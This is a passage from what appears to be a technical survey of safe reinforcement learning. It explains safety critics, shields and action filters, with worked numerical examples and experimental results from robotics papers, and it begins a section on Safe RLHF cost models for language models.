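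With a threshold ε, the switching rule is

```
execute the task policy's action      if Q(s, a) ≤ ε
execute the recovery policy's action  otherwise
```

The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a neural network trained to choose the action with the lowest score. The model-based version learns to predict the next state and searches several steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the lowest total score.

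### When the veto comes too late

Suppose the discount is 0.9, the threshold is 0.7, and a robot is sliding towards a wall it is certain to hit if it carries on. The score depends on how many steps away the crash is.

| Steps until the crash | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | Permit |
| 4 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | Permit |
| 3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | Block |
| 2 | 0.9² = 0.810 | Block |

The recovery policy takes over just in time if the robot can turn away in three steps, but too late if it needs four. With four steps left, the recovery policy could still save the robot, but the task policy keeps control because the critic's score of 0.656 is below the threshold. The critic gives the correct discounted score at every step in this example, but the discount keeps that score below the threshold until the robot can no longer escape.

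A threshold of 0.6 would solve the problem here because it blocks the crash with four steps left. But to choose it, the designer has to know how many steps an escape takes, which can vary from state to state.

Discounting also lowers the score of a delayed crash just as a lower probability would. An action with a 75% chance of a crash at the next step, and no risk after that, scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. It therefore passes at a threshold of 0.7, which few designers would want.

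With a discount of 1, the score would be the probability of a violation at any later time. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that very high discounts spread high scores over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. They chose discounts between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. In their maze task, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15. An action that leads to an inevitable crash three steps later scores 0.125 and is allowed, so actions are blocked only from two steps before the crash. In one of their block-lifting tasks, the discount was 0.85 and the threshold 0.35, so actions are blocked from six steps before an inevitable crash.

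### Why the critic needs examples of failure

If the training data contain no violations, *c* is 0 in every record. A critic that scores every action 0 then satisfies the equation, and nothing in the data can show that it is wrong. For example, a robot that has only ever driven carefully can't learn from its own records how close it can safely get to a wall.

Once the data include a crash, the last action before it gets a score near 0.9, the action before that gets one near 0.81, and so on back along the path. But these higher scores spread only through situations that the data cover. If the data show a robot hitting brick walls but never a glass door, the neural network's score for driving into a glass door is a guess.

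Recovery RL therefore starts with a set of recorded violations. In the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting tasks, they guided a robot arm towards a block and added random noise to its movements when it was close, which made it likely to knock something over. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on these records before the task policy took its first action, and both kept learning afterwards.

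| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

The records don't have to show the task being done successfully, so they can come from other tasks in the same environment. Designers can let a slow robot arm bump into plastic obstacles under supervision, but they can't let a car hit pedestrians to collect examples. When collecting examples would be that dangerous, they have to use a simulator or records of past accidents, and the critic then learns only the dangers that those contain.

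### The experiments

The first six tasks in the table were simulations. In the block-lifting tasks, the robot had to pick up a red block without toppling any blocks around it. The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive and delicate arms. The robot had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera.

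Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an ordinary learner and five earlier safety methods. One used a fixed penalty for violations. The other four used a safety critic to train a single policy for both reward and safety, mostly with variants of the Lagrangian method. Every method with a critic used the same critic design and the same recorded violations, so the comparison mainly tests how best to use a critic.

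The measure was

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training after the recorded data. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in the simulations. On the surgical robot it was three times as high, but there the researchers compared it only with the ordinary learner and one Lagrangian method, in three runs each. Many of the earlier methods completed the tasks about as often but had far more violations along the way.

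Learners with the same ratio can differ greatly in safety. A learner with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and so does one with 999 successes and nine violations. The ratio also excludes violations in the recorded data. This is fair when comparing methods that all used the data, but the ordinary learner and the fixed-penalty method didn't use it, so a comparison with either of them undercounts Recovery RL's violations.

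In the block-lifting tasks, only the model-based recovery policy clearly beat the earlier methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for errors in the critic better than a single network does. Near the moving arm, another method completed the task more often than Recovery RL.

They then removed parts of the system one at a time in the simpler block-lifting task. Without pretraining on recorded violations, the system performed much worse. Stopping updates to the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance much less. The system also rarely succeeded unless the training records paired the task policy's proposed action with the outcome of the recovery action. Pretraining on 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000 still worked well, but performance fell sharply with less data than that. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full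 one, it contained only about 18 of them.

### The violations that remained

Recovery RL reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when each remaining violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. If not, the critic had scored the action that led to the violation as acceptable.

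| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control (model-free, model-based) |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95%, 98% |
| Maze | 83%, 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72%, 58% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55%, 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0%, not tested |

The figures in the first two rows look encouraging for the critic, but they include cases in which it raised the alarm too late, as in the sliding example. The researchers suggest that a system with a weak recovery policy could use the critic to call a human supervisor instead. However, a person called three steps before a crash that takes four steps to avoid could not prevent it either.

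On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation that occurred, so the recovery policy never took over to prevent them. The critic had to estimate distances from small camera images, which is harder than working in a simulation that supplies exact positions.

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that the system avoids dangerous regions if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's score, but they claim no formal guarantee and leave a proof to future work. Either condition may fail for a trained network, especially in situations unlike the recorded ones.

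### Shaping the policy and overestimating the risk

Recovery RL took its critic from *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), which used it differently. Srinivasan and colleagues first train the critic, then use it to protect a policy that is learning new tasks. The estimated risk enters the policy's training through a Lagrange multiplier, much as a cost critic's estimate does in Lagrangian training, so the policy itself learns to avoid danger. At each step, the system also samples actions from the policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below the threshold.

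Drawing again works well when the policy often proposes safe actions. If only one proposal in a hundred is safe, finding a safe one takes 100 draws on average, and if the policy never proposes a safe action, the system has none to choose. A recovery policy looks for the least risky action directly. That may partly explain why Recovery RL did better than drawing again with the same critic and data, although the two methods also train their task policies differently.

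Srinivasan and colleagues report far fewer failures during learning than with earlier methods, and a guarantee of safety under standard assumptions. They identify inputs outside the critic's training data as a problem for future work. A generator that explores will keep producing such inputs, because exploration means searching for better ways to do the task than those in the data.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same weakness by deliberately training a critic to overestimate risk. If the limit is 15% and an ordinary critic estimates an action's risk at 12% when it is really 20%, the action passes. If the critic never underestimates risk, no action riskier than 15% can pass, even if the estimates are otherwise inaccurate.

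Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure at every training iteration, so their work addresses safety during learning as well as in the final policy. The constraint holds with high probability but is not guaranteed.

Overestimation protects the system only if the estimate is in fact too high. In the example, adding 2 percentage points to the critic's score would still let the action pass, while adding 8 would stop it. But nobody knows how large the error is in a region with no recorded failures, so nobody can check whether the correction is large enough. A larger correction is safer but blocks more harmless actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues analyse this trade-off between safety and policy improvement, and prove that in the long run their method converges no more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning.

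### Scoring an action by what the backup could still do

Recovery RL's critic scores each action on the assumption that the task policy will keep acting whenever its proposals pass. An unsafe task policy can therefore raise the risk score of an action that a good backup could easily recover from. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) makes this criticism and instead scores an action by the probability of a violation if the system takes that action now and the backup policy controls every later step. Model predictive shielding applies the same test by simulation.

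RECREG also counts every violation equally, however late it happens. In the sliding example, suppose again that the robot needs four steps to turn away. With five steps left, one more step towards the wall still leaves enough room, so the score is 0 and the action passes. With four steps left, one more step would make the crash unavoidable, so the score is 1 and the backup takes over while it can still turn the robot away.

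The method accepts rules about sequences of events, not just forbidden states. It tracks them with a small state machine, like the one that recorded how long the water tank's valve had been open. It also sets a separate risk limit for each step, and the limits must add up to no more than the total the designer accepts. One suitable sequence is

εₜ = 6ε / (π² (*t* + 1)²), for *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

where π is the number 3.14…. With a total limit ε of 5%, this allows a risk of 3.04% at the first step, 0.76% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. Small permitted risks then can't accumulate without limit, as they do under a fixed threshold, but the shield becomes very strict as the episode goes on.

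Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that the chance of any violation stays below ε, whatever the task policy proposes, if the step limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk at the start is also below ε. But the two risks can add up to more than ε. Suppose ε is 5% and the first step's limit is 3.04%. Every action at that step, including the backup's, carries a 4% risk, and later steps are dangerous only if the task policy takes risks. The shield rejects the first proposal because its risk is above the limit, and the backup then runs the same 4% risk. The remaining step limits still allow almost 2% in total, so the overall risk can approach 6%. The guarantee holds if the backup starts with no risk, or if the designer subtracts the backup's starting risk from ε before setting the step limits.

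The theorem also takes for granted that the system calculates each action's risk correctly. RECREG has three ways of doing so, and they give very different protection during training:

- If the transition probabilities are known, a program calculates the risks before training, and the guarantee applies from the first action.
- If they are unknown, the program can estimate them from the learner's experience. The guarantee then applies only after enough visits to every combination of state and action.
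- A critic can learn the risks directly, without any model. Its scores are proven to become correct in the long run, which guarantees nothing about the early part of training.

The number of visits in the second case grows with (*H*/ε′)² × |*S*|, where *H* is the number of steps the program looks ahead, ε′ is the accepted error in the risk and |*S*| is the number of states. With ten steps, an error of 1% and 100 states, this is 1,000² × 100, or 100 million visits to each combination, before multiplying by a constant and a logarithmic factor. Few learners will collect that much data, so in practice the second case also depends on how accurate the estimates are.

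All three versions assume that a danger shows up within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer brake in time, since it will soon hit the obstacle. The convergence proofs for the learned critic cover problems small enough to store a separate score for every state and action.

In simulated grid worlds and similar tasks, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the exceptions were in the larger tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, in which the generator divides a risk budget among the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four test environments. For example, in a grid world with bombs where 99% of episodes had to be safe, RECREG scored 26.3 with 99.7% of episodes safe, while ProbShield scored 19.0 with 98.5% safe.

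A version with neural networks played Seaquest, the submarine game from the original tests of shielding. Its rules included never being hit by an enemy, a danger the earlier hand-built shield left out. This version earned more reward than the other safety methods and had a low rate of violations. The learned model of the game made it possible to cover this danger, but the theory applies only if that model is accurate enough.

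### Judging a whole manoeuvre

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies a critic to longer decisions. The generator chooses between options, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as "drive to the next junction on the left". The critic estimates the probability that every step of an option will be safe. If each of an option's ten steps is independently safe with probability 99%, the whole option is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A shield that checks only the next step would estimate the risk at 1%.

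The critic again uses a recursive equation:

```
P(safe | s, o) = average of  p(s, a) · [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)]
```

Here *p*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the next action is safe, and β(*s*′) is the probability that option *o* ends in the next state. There is no discount, so a danger near the end of an option counts fully. But the calculation stops when the option does, so an option that ends safely at a junction with no safe exit still gets a high score.

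The shield multiplies the generator's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the generator chooses a dangerous option 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, and their estimated safety is 0.1 and 1, respectively. The products are 0.09 and 0.10, so the system still takes the dangerous option about 47% of the time. Unlike Recovery RL's threshold, this method rules out an option only if its estimated safety is zero.

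Ascari and colleagues prove that if no option lasts longer than *N* steps, repeating the calculation *N* times gives the one correct set of safety probabilities. The critic therefore has a well-defined target, but the theorem doesn't show that a trained critic reaches it or that the system is safe.

This critic learns what is dangerous from a written rule, such as "do not enter a cell with a pedestrian", so the program can label a step as unsafe before anything has gone wrong, which reduces the need for recorded accidents. However, the critic still has to observe where each option leads, and the tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

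The tests used a simulated city grid where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours. On a small map, the vehicle had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last action instead of taking the new one, so it had to plan ahead to avoid people. A critic trained in advance allowed 98% fewer violations than a one-step shield, and one that learned alongside the policy allowed 75% fewer. On a large map, the critic trained in advance allowed almost no violations. The one that learned alongside the policy allowed 83% fewer than a Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method averaged 773 violations in its tuning runs, so this critic probably still allowed more than 100.

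### Scoring the severity of harm

Most of these critics learn from labels that record only whether something went wrong. *FAITH*, the humanoid robot's filter by Zhang and colleagues, uses a graded measure *h* instead. It is positive when part of the robot is inside a protected region and negative when the robot is clear of it, and its size shows by how much. Ignoring the discount, the critic's score is

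Q(*s*, *a*) = max( *h*(*s*), lowest possible Q in the next state ).

This is the peak harm that the filter uses to judge an action. A robot that stops 2 centimetres from a person now gets a different score from one that stops a metre away, so the critic can learn something about danger from safe runs, provided that engineers can define such a measure. Thananjeyan and colleagues used yes-or-no labels because such labels are easier to supply.

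Training still requires a discount, which can hide a distant violation as it does in Recovery RL. The training target is

(1 − γ) · *h*(*s*) + γ · max( *h*(*s*), Q in the next state ).

Suppose γ is 0.9, and *h* stays at −0.2 until a sudden violation raises it to 0.1. One step before the violation, the score is 0.1 × (−0.2) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.07. It is 0.043 two steps before, 0.019 three steps before and −0.003 four steps before. A filter that accepts any score of zero or less would permit the action four steps before the violation. A discount closer to 1 or an added safety margin makes this less likely, but Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate.

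Their experiments also show that a critic needs to learn from runs of the safe backup policy as well as from examples of failure. During training, the backup policy sometimes takes control, and the critic learns from the results. When the researchers replaced these runs with runs of the filtered task policy, the share of safe episodes in a simple braking task fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between training runs. In a simulated car task, it fell from 100% to 97.7%. This is probably because the critic has to predict what would happen if the robot acted as safely as possible, and it had seldom observed that without the backup's runs.

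The system also keeps old records of violations and near misses in a large memory, which helps prevent the kind of forgetting that affected the Pong agent in *Trial without Error*.

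## What a policy learns when a filter overrides it

In Recovery RL, the task policy rarely succeeded unless its training records paired the action it had proposed with the outcome of the recovery policy's action. These records are accurate if the recovery policy is treated as part of the environment, even though the proposed action was never carried out. For example, if a car's task policy proposes to accelerate and the recovery policy brakes instead, the record correctly shows that the proposal to accelerate led to the car slowing down.

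*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the conditions under which a policy trained behind a perfect filter can earn as much reward as the best safe policy. Hsu and colleagues had already attributed this property to such filters.

### The filtered MDP

The theory starts with an MDP in which some states are failures that the system must avoid with probability one. Within the largest safe set, an action counts as safe if every possible next state is also in the set. A perfect filter φ takes the state *s* and the proposed action *a*, and meets two conditions:

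```
φ(s, a) is a safe action    for every proposal a
φ(s, a) = a                 if a is already safe
```

The definition doesn't specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one.

In the filtered MDP, this filter is part of the environment. The policy may propose any action, but the reward and the next state result from φ(*s*, *a*). Alshiekh and colleagues merged the environment and the shield in a similar way, and concluded that the learner finds the best policy that the shield permits. A perfect filter permits every safe action, so Oh and colleagues can compare the result with the best safe policy.

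### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem makes three claims about training in the filtered MDP:

- The system never leaves the largest safe set, whatever policies the learning algorithm produces along the way.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy earns within ε of the best possible total in the filtered MDP, the same policy behind the same filter earns within ε of the best total that any perfectly safe policy can earn.

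The first claim is the usual argument for safe sets, and the second is the convergence argument that Alshiekh and colleagues made for shields. The third rests on an equation that holds in every state:

```
max over all proposals a of   [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · (average V after φ(s, a)) ]
  =  max over safe actions a of  [ r(s, a) + γ · (average V after a) ]
```

Here *V* is the value of the next state. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. It never returns an unsafe action, and it returns any safe action the policy proposes. Searching over all proposals therefore leads to the same best executed action as searching over safe actions alone, and the best long-run totals are also equal.

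The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The largest safe set is not empty, and every training episode starts inside it. (The set must also be closed, and the functions involved must meet technical conditions of measurability.)
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists and stays the same.
- The learning algorithm's own conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold with the filter on.

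The third claim also requires the same filter to stay on after training.

These assumptions exclude some of the hard cases described earlier, such as floors where every step carries some risk and people who change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so a filter could still make learning much slower.

### A filter that is too strict or too lax

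Suppose a delivery robot chooses between three routes on each trip. A detour earns 6 and a narrow passage earns 10, and both are always safe. A wet ramp earns 12, but one crossing in 100 wrecks the robot and earns nothing, so the average reward on the ramp is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88.

| Filter | Blocked routes | Route the policy learns | Average reward | Chance of a wreck per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
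| Perfect | Ramp | Passage | 10 | 0% |
| Too strict | Ramp and passage | Detour | 6 | 0% |
| Too lax | None | Ramp | 11.88 | 1% |

The strict filter might block the passage because its model overestimates the robot's width. The first two claims still hold, but the robot loses 4 units of reward per trip, and further training cannot recover them.

The lax filter is much worse. Training contains no safety term, so only the small loss of average reward discourages the policy from taking the ramp, and it learns to take the ramp every time. A random policy would take it on only a third of its trips. Training thus makes the filter's error more dangerous, as it did when the Road Runner generator found the corner that the blocker missed.

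### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, the car got more reward for driving fast along a circle and again had to stay inside a wall.

No perfect filter was available for a car with 40 or more sensor readings, so the researchers used two approximations. Both relied on a fallback policy and a safety critic trained for 2 million steps. The value-based filter switched to the fallback policy if the critic's score was too low. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could stop safely. Model predictive shielding uses the same test.

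The comparison methods were CPO and ordinary SAC, which had no filter but ended an episode after a violation. Each method had five training runs.

| Method | Violations in training | Return in the Goal task | Return in the Circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None in either task | Matched SAC or better | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | Matched SAC or better | About the same as SAC |
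| SAC | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | Similar to the filtered policies | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower at first, similar after longer training | Very low at first, still below the rollout-based filter later |

In the Circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster. Driving fast near the wall earns reward but often ends in a crash, and the filter kept those crashes out of the training data. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoided every obstacle, so the filter had less effect on learning speed.

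These results support the claim of safe learning more strongly than the claim of optimality. Nobody knows the best safe return in either task, so matching SAC doesn't show that a policy reached it. But the violation counts cover only the training of the task policy (100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task), not the 2 million steps that produced the fallback policy and its critic. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several values and keeping the one with high return and few violations. On a real car, the trials with the worse thresholds would have caused damage.

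### Which action gets the credit

After a filter overrides a policy, the step can be recorded for training in three ways. Suppose a driving policy proposes to accelerate, the filter brakes instead, and the step earns a reward of −1 for lost time.

| Rule | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposal | Accelerate | −1 |
| Credit the executed action | Brake | −1 |
| Credit the proposal with a penalty | Accelerate | −1 minus the penalty |

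Crediting the outcome to the action the policy proposed, rather than the one the filter substituted, is consistent if the filter counts as part of the environment. Recovery RL credits outcomes this way for its task policy, and the convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues for correcting shields also treats the shield as part of the environment. An ordinary learning algorithm then works unmodified. However, if the filter overrides a proposal to accelerate, the policy never learns that accelerating was dangerous. The record is also accurate only for the filter that produced it, and becomes false if engineers later loosen that filter to permit the acceleration.

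FAITH, the humanoid robot's system, has a filter that also learns. Zhang and colleagues train FAITH's task policy on new runs, and train the critic, the backup policy and the filter on stored runs. This limits the damage from outdated credit, because the task policy doesn't learn from runs made with an earlier version of the filter.

If the critic credits the executed action rather than the one the policy proposed, its record stays accurate after the filter changes, because braking slows a car whichever filter is in use. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) train their critic this way in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes a system with extra variables so that its motion becomes approximately linear. The filter limits each action using a barrier condition with an added margin for prediction errors.

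They prove that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered system, and they argue that a critic trained on proposed actions is generally inconsistent with the recorded transitions. That criticism applies only if the critic is meant to describe the physical environment. In the filtered MDP, which treats the filter as part of the environment, it is correct to pair proposed actions with the recorded transitions.

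The inconsistency arises when a design mixes the two views. Kushwaha and Biron's critic learns only from executed actions, but the policy update uses it to score the policy's raw proposals. If the filter has never let the car accelerate near a wall, the critic's score for doing so is a guess. The update therefore penalizes proposals that break the barrier condition, which pushes the policy back towards actions the critic has learned from. Kushwaha and Biron do not claim a formal guarantee that this update improves the policy.

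The third rule, a penalty on the reward, also gives a consistent MDP, because the penalty depends only on the state and the proposal, but this MDP has a different goal. In the grid-world tests of Alshiekh and colleagues, penalising corrected proposals led to a worse path. The human overseer in *Trial without Error* replaced the normal reward with a penalty each time they blocked an action.

### Why learning can stall

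*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that replace an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action. Such a filter maps many proposals to the same executed action, an effect the paper calls action aliasing.

In the earlier safety-layer example, the filter corrected a proposal of (1, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). It would also correct (0.7, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2). All three proposals lead to the same reward and next state, so an accurate critic gives them the same score. Lowering the first component from 1 to 0.9 would not change that score, so training on it doesn't teach the policy to lower the component.

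This doesn't harm the executed action if the best first component is 0.4. If the best value is 0.1, the policy can get stuck at an executed value of 0.4 because a small change in the proposal doesn't improve the result. Exploration helps only if some proposals fall below 0.4. Learning can still adjust the second component, which the filter does not change.

Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a quadrotor balancing task. They trained a critic for one state and then updated a policy 50 times to increase the critic's score. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy kept proposing actions outside the safe region, and the filter's corrected action was not the best one either.

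The filter can instead be the last layer of the policy, so that training calculates how each change in the proposal would alter the executed action. The critic then has to score only safe actions. But moving the proposal from 1 to 0.9 still leaves the executed action at 0.4, so the calculated effect is zero. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this zero always occurs, whereas a critic's errors can accidentally provide a useful slope when the filter is in the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. With suitable remedies, putting the filter in the policy matched or outperformed putting it in the environment across a range of tasks.

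They also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. Even the training updates are identical for a class of algorithms, including the standard method A2C, that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of each state.

These findings are consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues. The theorem describes where an algorithm ends up if it converges to the best policy, and aliasing is one reason a gradient-based algorithm may not reach that policy.

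A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty equal to *w* times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Proposing 0.9 instead of 1 then reduces the penalty, so the policy moves towards the safe region. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including some on real quadrotors, in which this penalty often worked better than a constant one or none.

The penalty can also make the policy too cautious. Suppose the reward equals the first component of the executed action, which the filter caps at 0.4, and exploration adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. Without a penalty, the policy can aim for 0.5 or more and always execute 0.4. With *w* = 10, it does best by aiming for 0.35. It then executes 0.25 half the time and 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.325. A policy with no random exploration would avoid this loss by proposing exactly 0.4.

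Learning can also fail because the filter intervenes too often. Kushwaha and Biron trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk below a speed limit and varied how much of its safety margin the robot could use up in one step. They did one training run at each of the stricter settings.

| Share of the margin allowed per step | Steps with an override | Steps with a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
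| 90% | Not stated | 37.0% | 2,607 |
| 70% | 85% | 6.7% | About 26 |
| 50% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 3,405 |

At 70%, the filter took over so often that the robot never learned to walk properly, and the low violation rate is mostly a result of that failure. At 50%, the motors could seldom satisfy the condition, so the filter relaxed it and let most proposals through. The Koopman model predicted the robot's speed badly because the speed changes abruptly with each foot strike. The model was accurate on an easier task, in which a cart had to balance a pole while staying within a fixed stretch of track. The cart had no violations in the final tests and got as much reward as with unfiltered SAC.

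### Adding a filter after training

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested whether a policy trained without a filter can be made safe by adding one later. They used four-legged robots that compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The theorem extends to two-player games. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. If both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies. This result does not cover opponents willing to take unsafe actions.

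The researchers trained their method, S2C, with a learned filter switched on. They trained four other methods without the filter, then tested those methods with and without it. In the symmetric game, both robots try to score, and in the asymmetric game, one attacks and the other defends. The table shows percentages, and the figure after each arrow is the result with the filter added.

| Method | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, asymmetric | Safe games, asymmetric |
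|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the episode at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 |
| S2C, filter on from the start | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |

Adding the filter usually made play safer. It changed win rates only slightly in the symmetric game, but in the asymmetric game three of the four methods won noticeably less often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept interrupting them. S2C had learned to choose tactics that seldom triggered the filter.

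Even with its filter, S2C broke a safety rule in 10% of symmetric games. Against a human opponent on a real field, it completed its task in seven of ten trials in each role. It avoided violations in eight trials as the attacker and nine as the defender.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter can require a lot of computation. A central filter for a team of robots needs every robot's position and proposed action, and the number of pairs that might collide grows with the square of the team's size. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 milliseconds per decision for a filter covering 20 simulated robots, compared with 0.6 milliseconds per robot for a policy without a filter.

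In one study, three robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) behind a filter that prevented every collision. When the filter was switched off for testing, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of episodes had a collision. The filter had made dangerous proposals harmless during training, so nothing had discouraged the policy from making them.

Their solution has two parts. The first trains the policy only on executed actions, using implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that never evaluates actions missing from the records. This avoids guesses about unsafe proposals, but the records still contain few near-collision states because the filter keeps the robots out of them.

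The second part, called distillation, fills that gap. A program generates artificial states in which robots are close to each other or to an obstacle, so no robot has to enter such states. For each one, the program computes the action a simple goal-seeking controller would take, applies the filter to it and trains the policy to copy the result. The table shows tests without a filter, first with three robots and then with 16, a number the policies had never trained with.

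| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC behind the filter | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both parts | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

With three robots, learning from executed actions prevented most collisions, but only distillation prevented all of them. With 16 robots, adding the reward-based part helped more robots reach their goals but also caused more collisions.

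Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their method with CBF-RL, which trains a policy with a filter in place and uses extra rewards to discourage actions that would trigger it. CBF-RL had collisions in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in 44% when the policy controlled the acceleration of three robots that could see only nearby objects and had to avoid four obstacles.

The full method had no collisions in 300 test episodes in each of six settings where robots sensed only their surroundings. If the episodes are independent, the true collision rate in each setting could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). When the robots could observe the whole scene, the same method had collisions in 7% to 8% of episodes in the hardest setting, because the robots passed too close to the obstacles.

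The method comes with a proof that small errors don't add up to a collision when the policy sets the robot's velocity directly. Suppose the filter adds a 10-centimetre margin around each obstacle and limits the robot's approach speed to 100% of its remaining distance to that margin per second. If the unfiltered policy never exceeds this limit by more than 5 centimetres per second, the robot can enter the margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long it runs.

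A trained network may occasionally make larger errors, so Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the probability of a collision at each step:

*C* × (average squared excess speed) / (α*ρ*)².

Here ρ is the margin, α is the permitted rate, and the average covers the states used for distillation. The robot in use may visit any group of states at most *C* times as often as the program generated that group in training. With *C* = 1 and a typical excess of 1 centimetre per second, the bound is 0.01² / 0.1², or 1% per step. Summed over 100 steps, or five seconds, the bound reaches 100%, so it rules out nothing.

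The proof is weaker for robots whose policy controls acceleration, as in the 16-robot test, and Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements for those. They also flew small Crazyflie drones, three or five at a time, with no filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

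## Language models with a cost model or an action filter

A language model is a generator whose actions are pieces of text. A chatbot's action is a whole reply. For an agent, a language model that uses software to carry out tasks, an action may be a click, a payment or a line of code. Researchers have adapted both main designs from robotics to these models. One trains the model under a cost limit, and the other checks its actions while it runs.

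### Separate scores for help and harm

Developers usually train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. If two replies have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*R*₂ − *R*₁)).

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 73%. The language model then trains to earn high scores.

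A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a murder is harmless but unhelpful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained two models in *Safe RLHF*. Crowdworkers labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked the replies to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels set its zero point, so that a harmful reply should score above 0 and a harmless one below 0.

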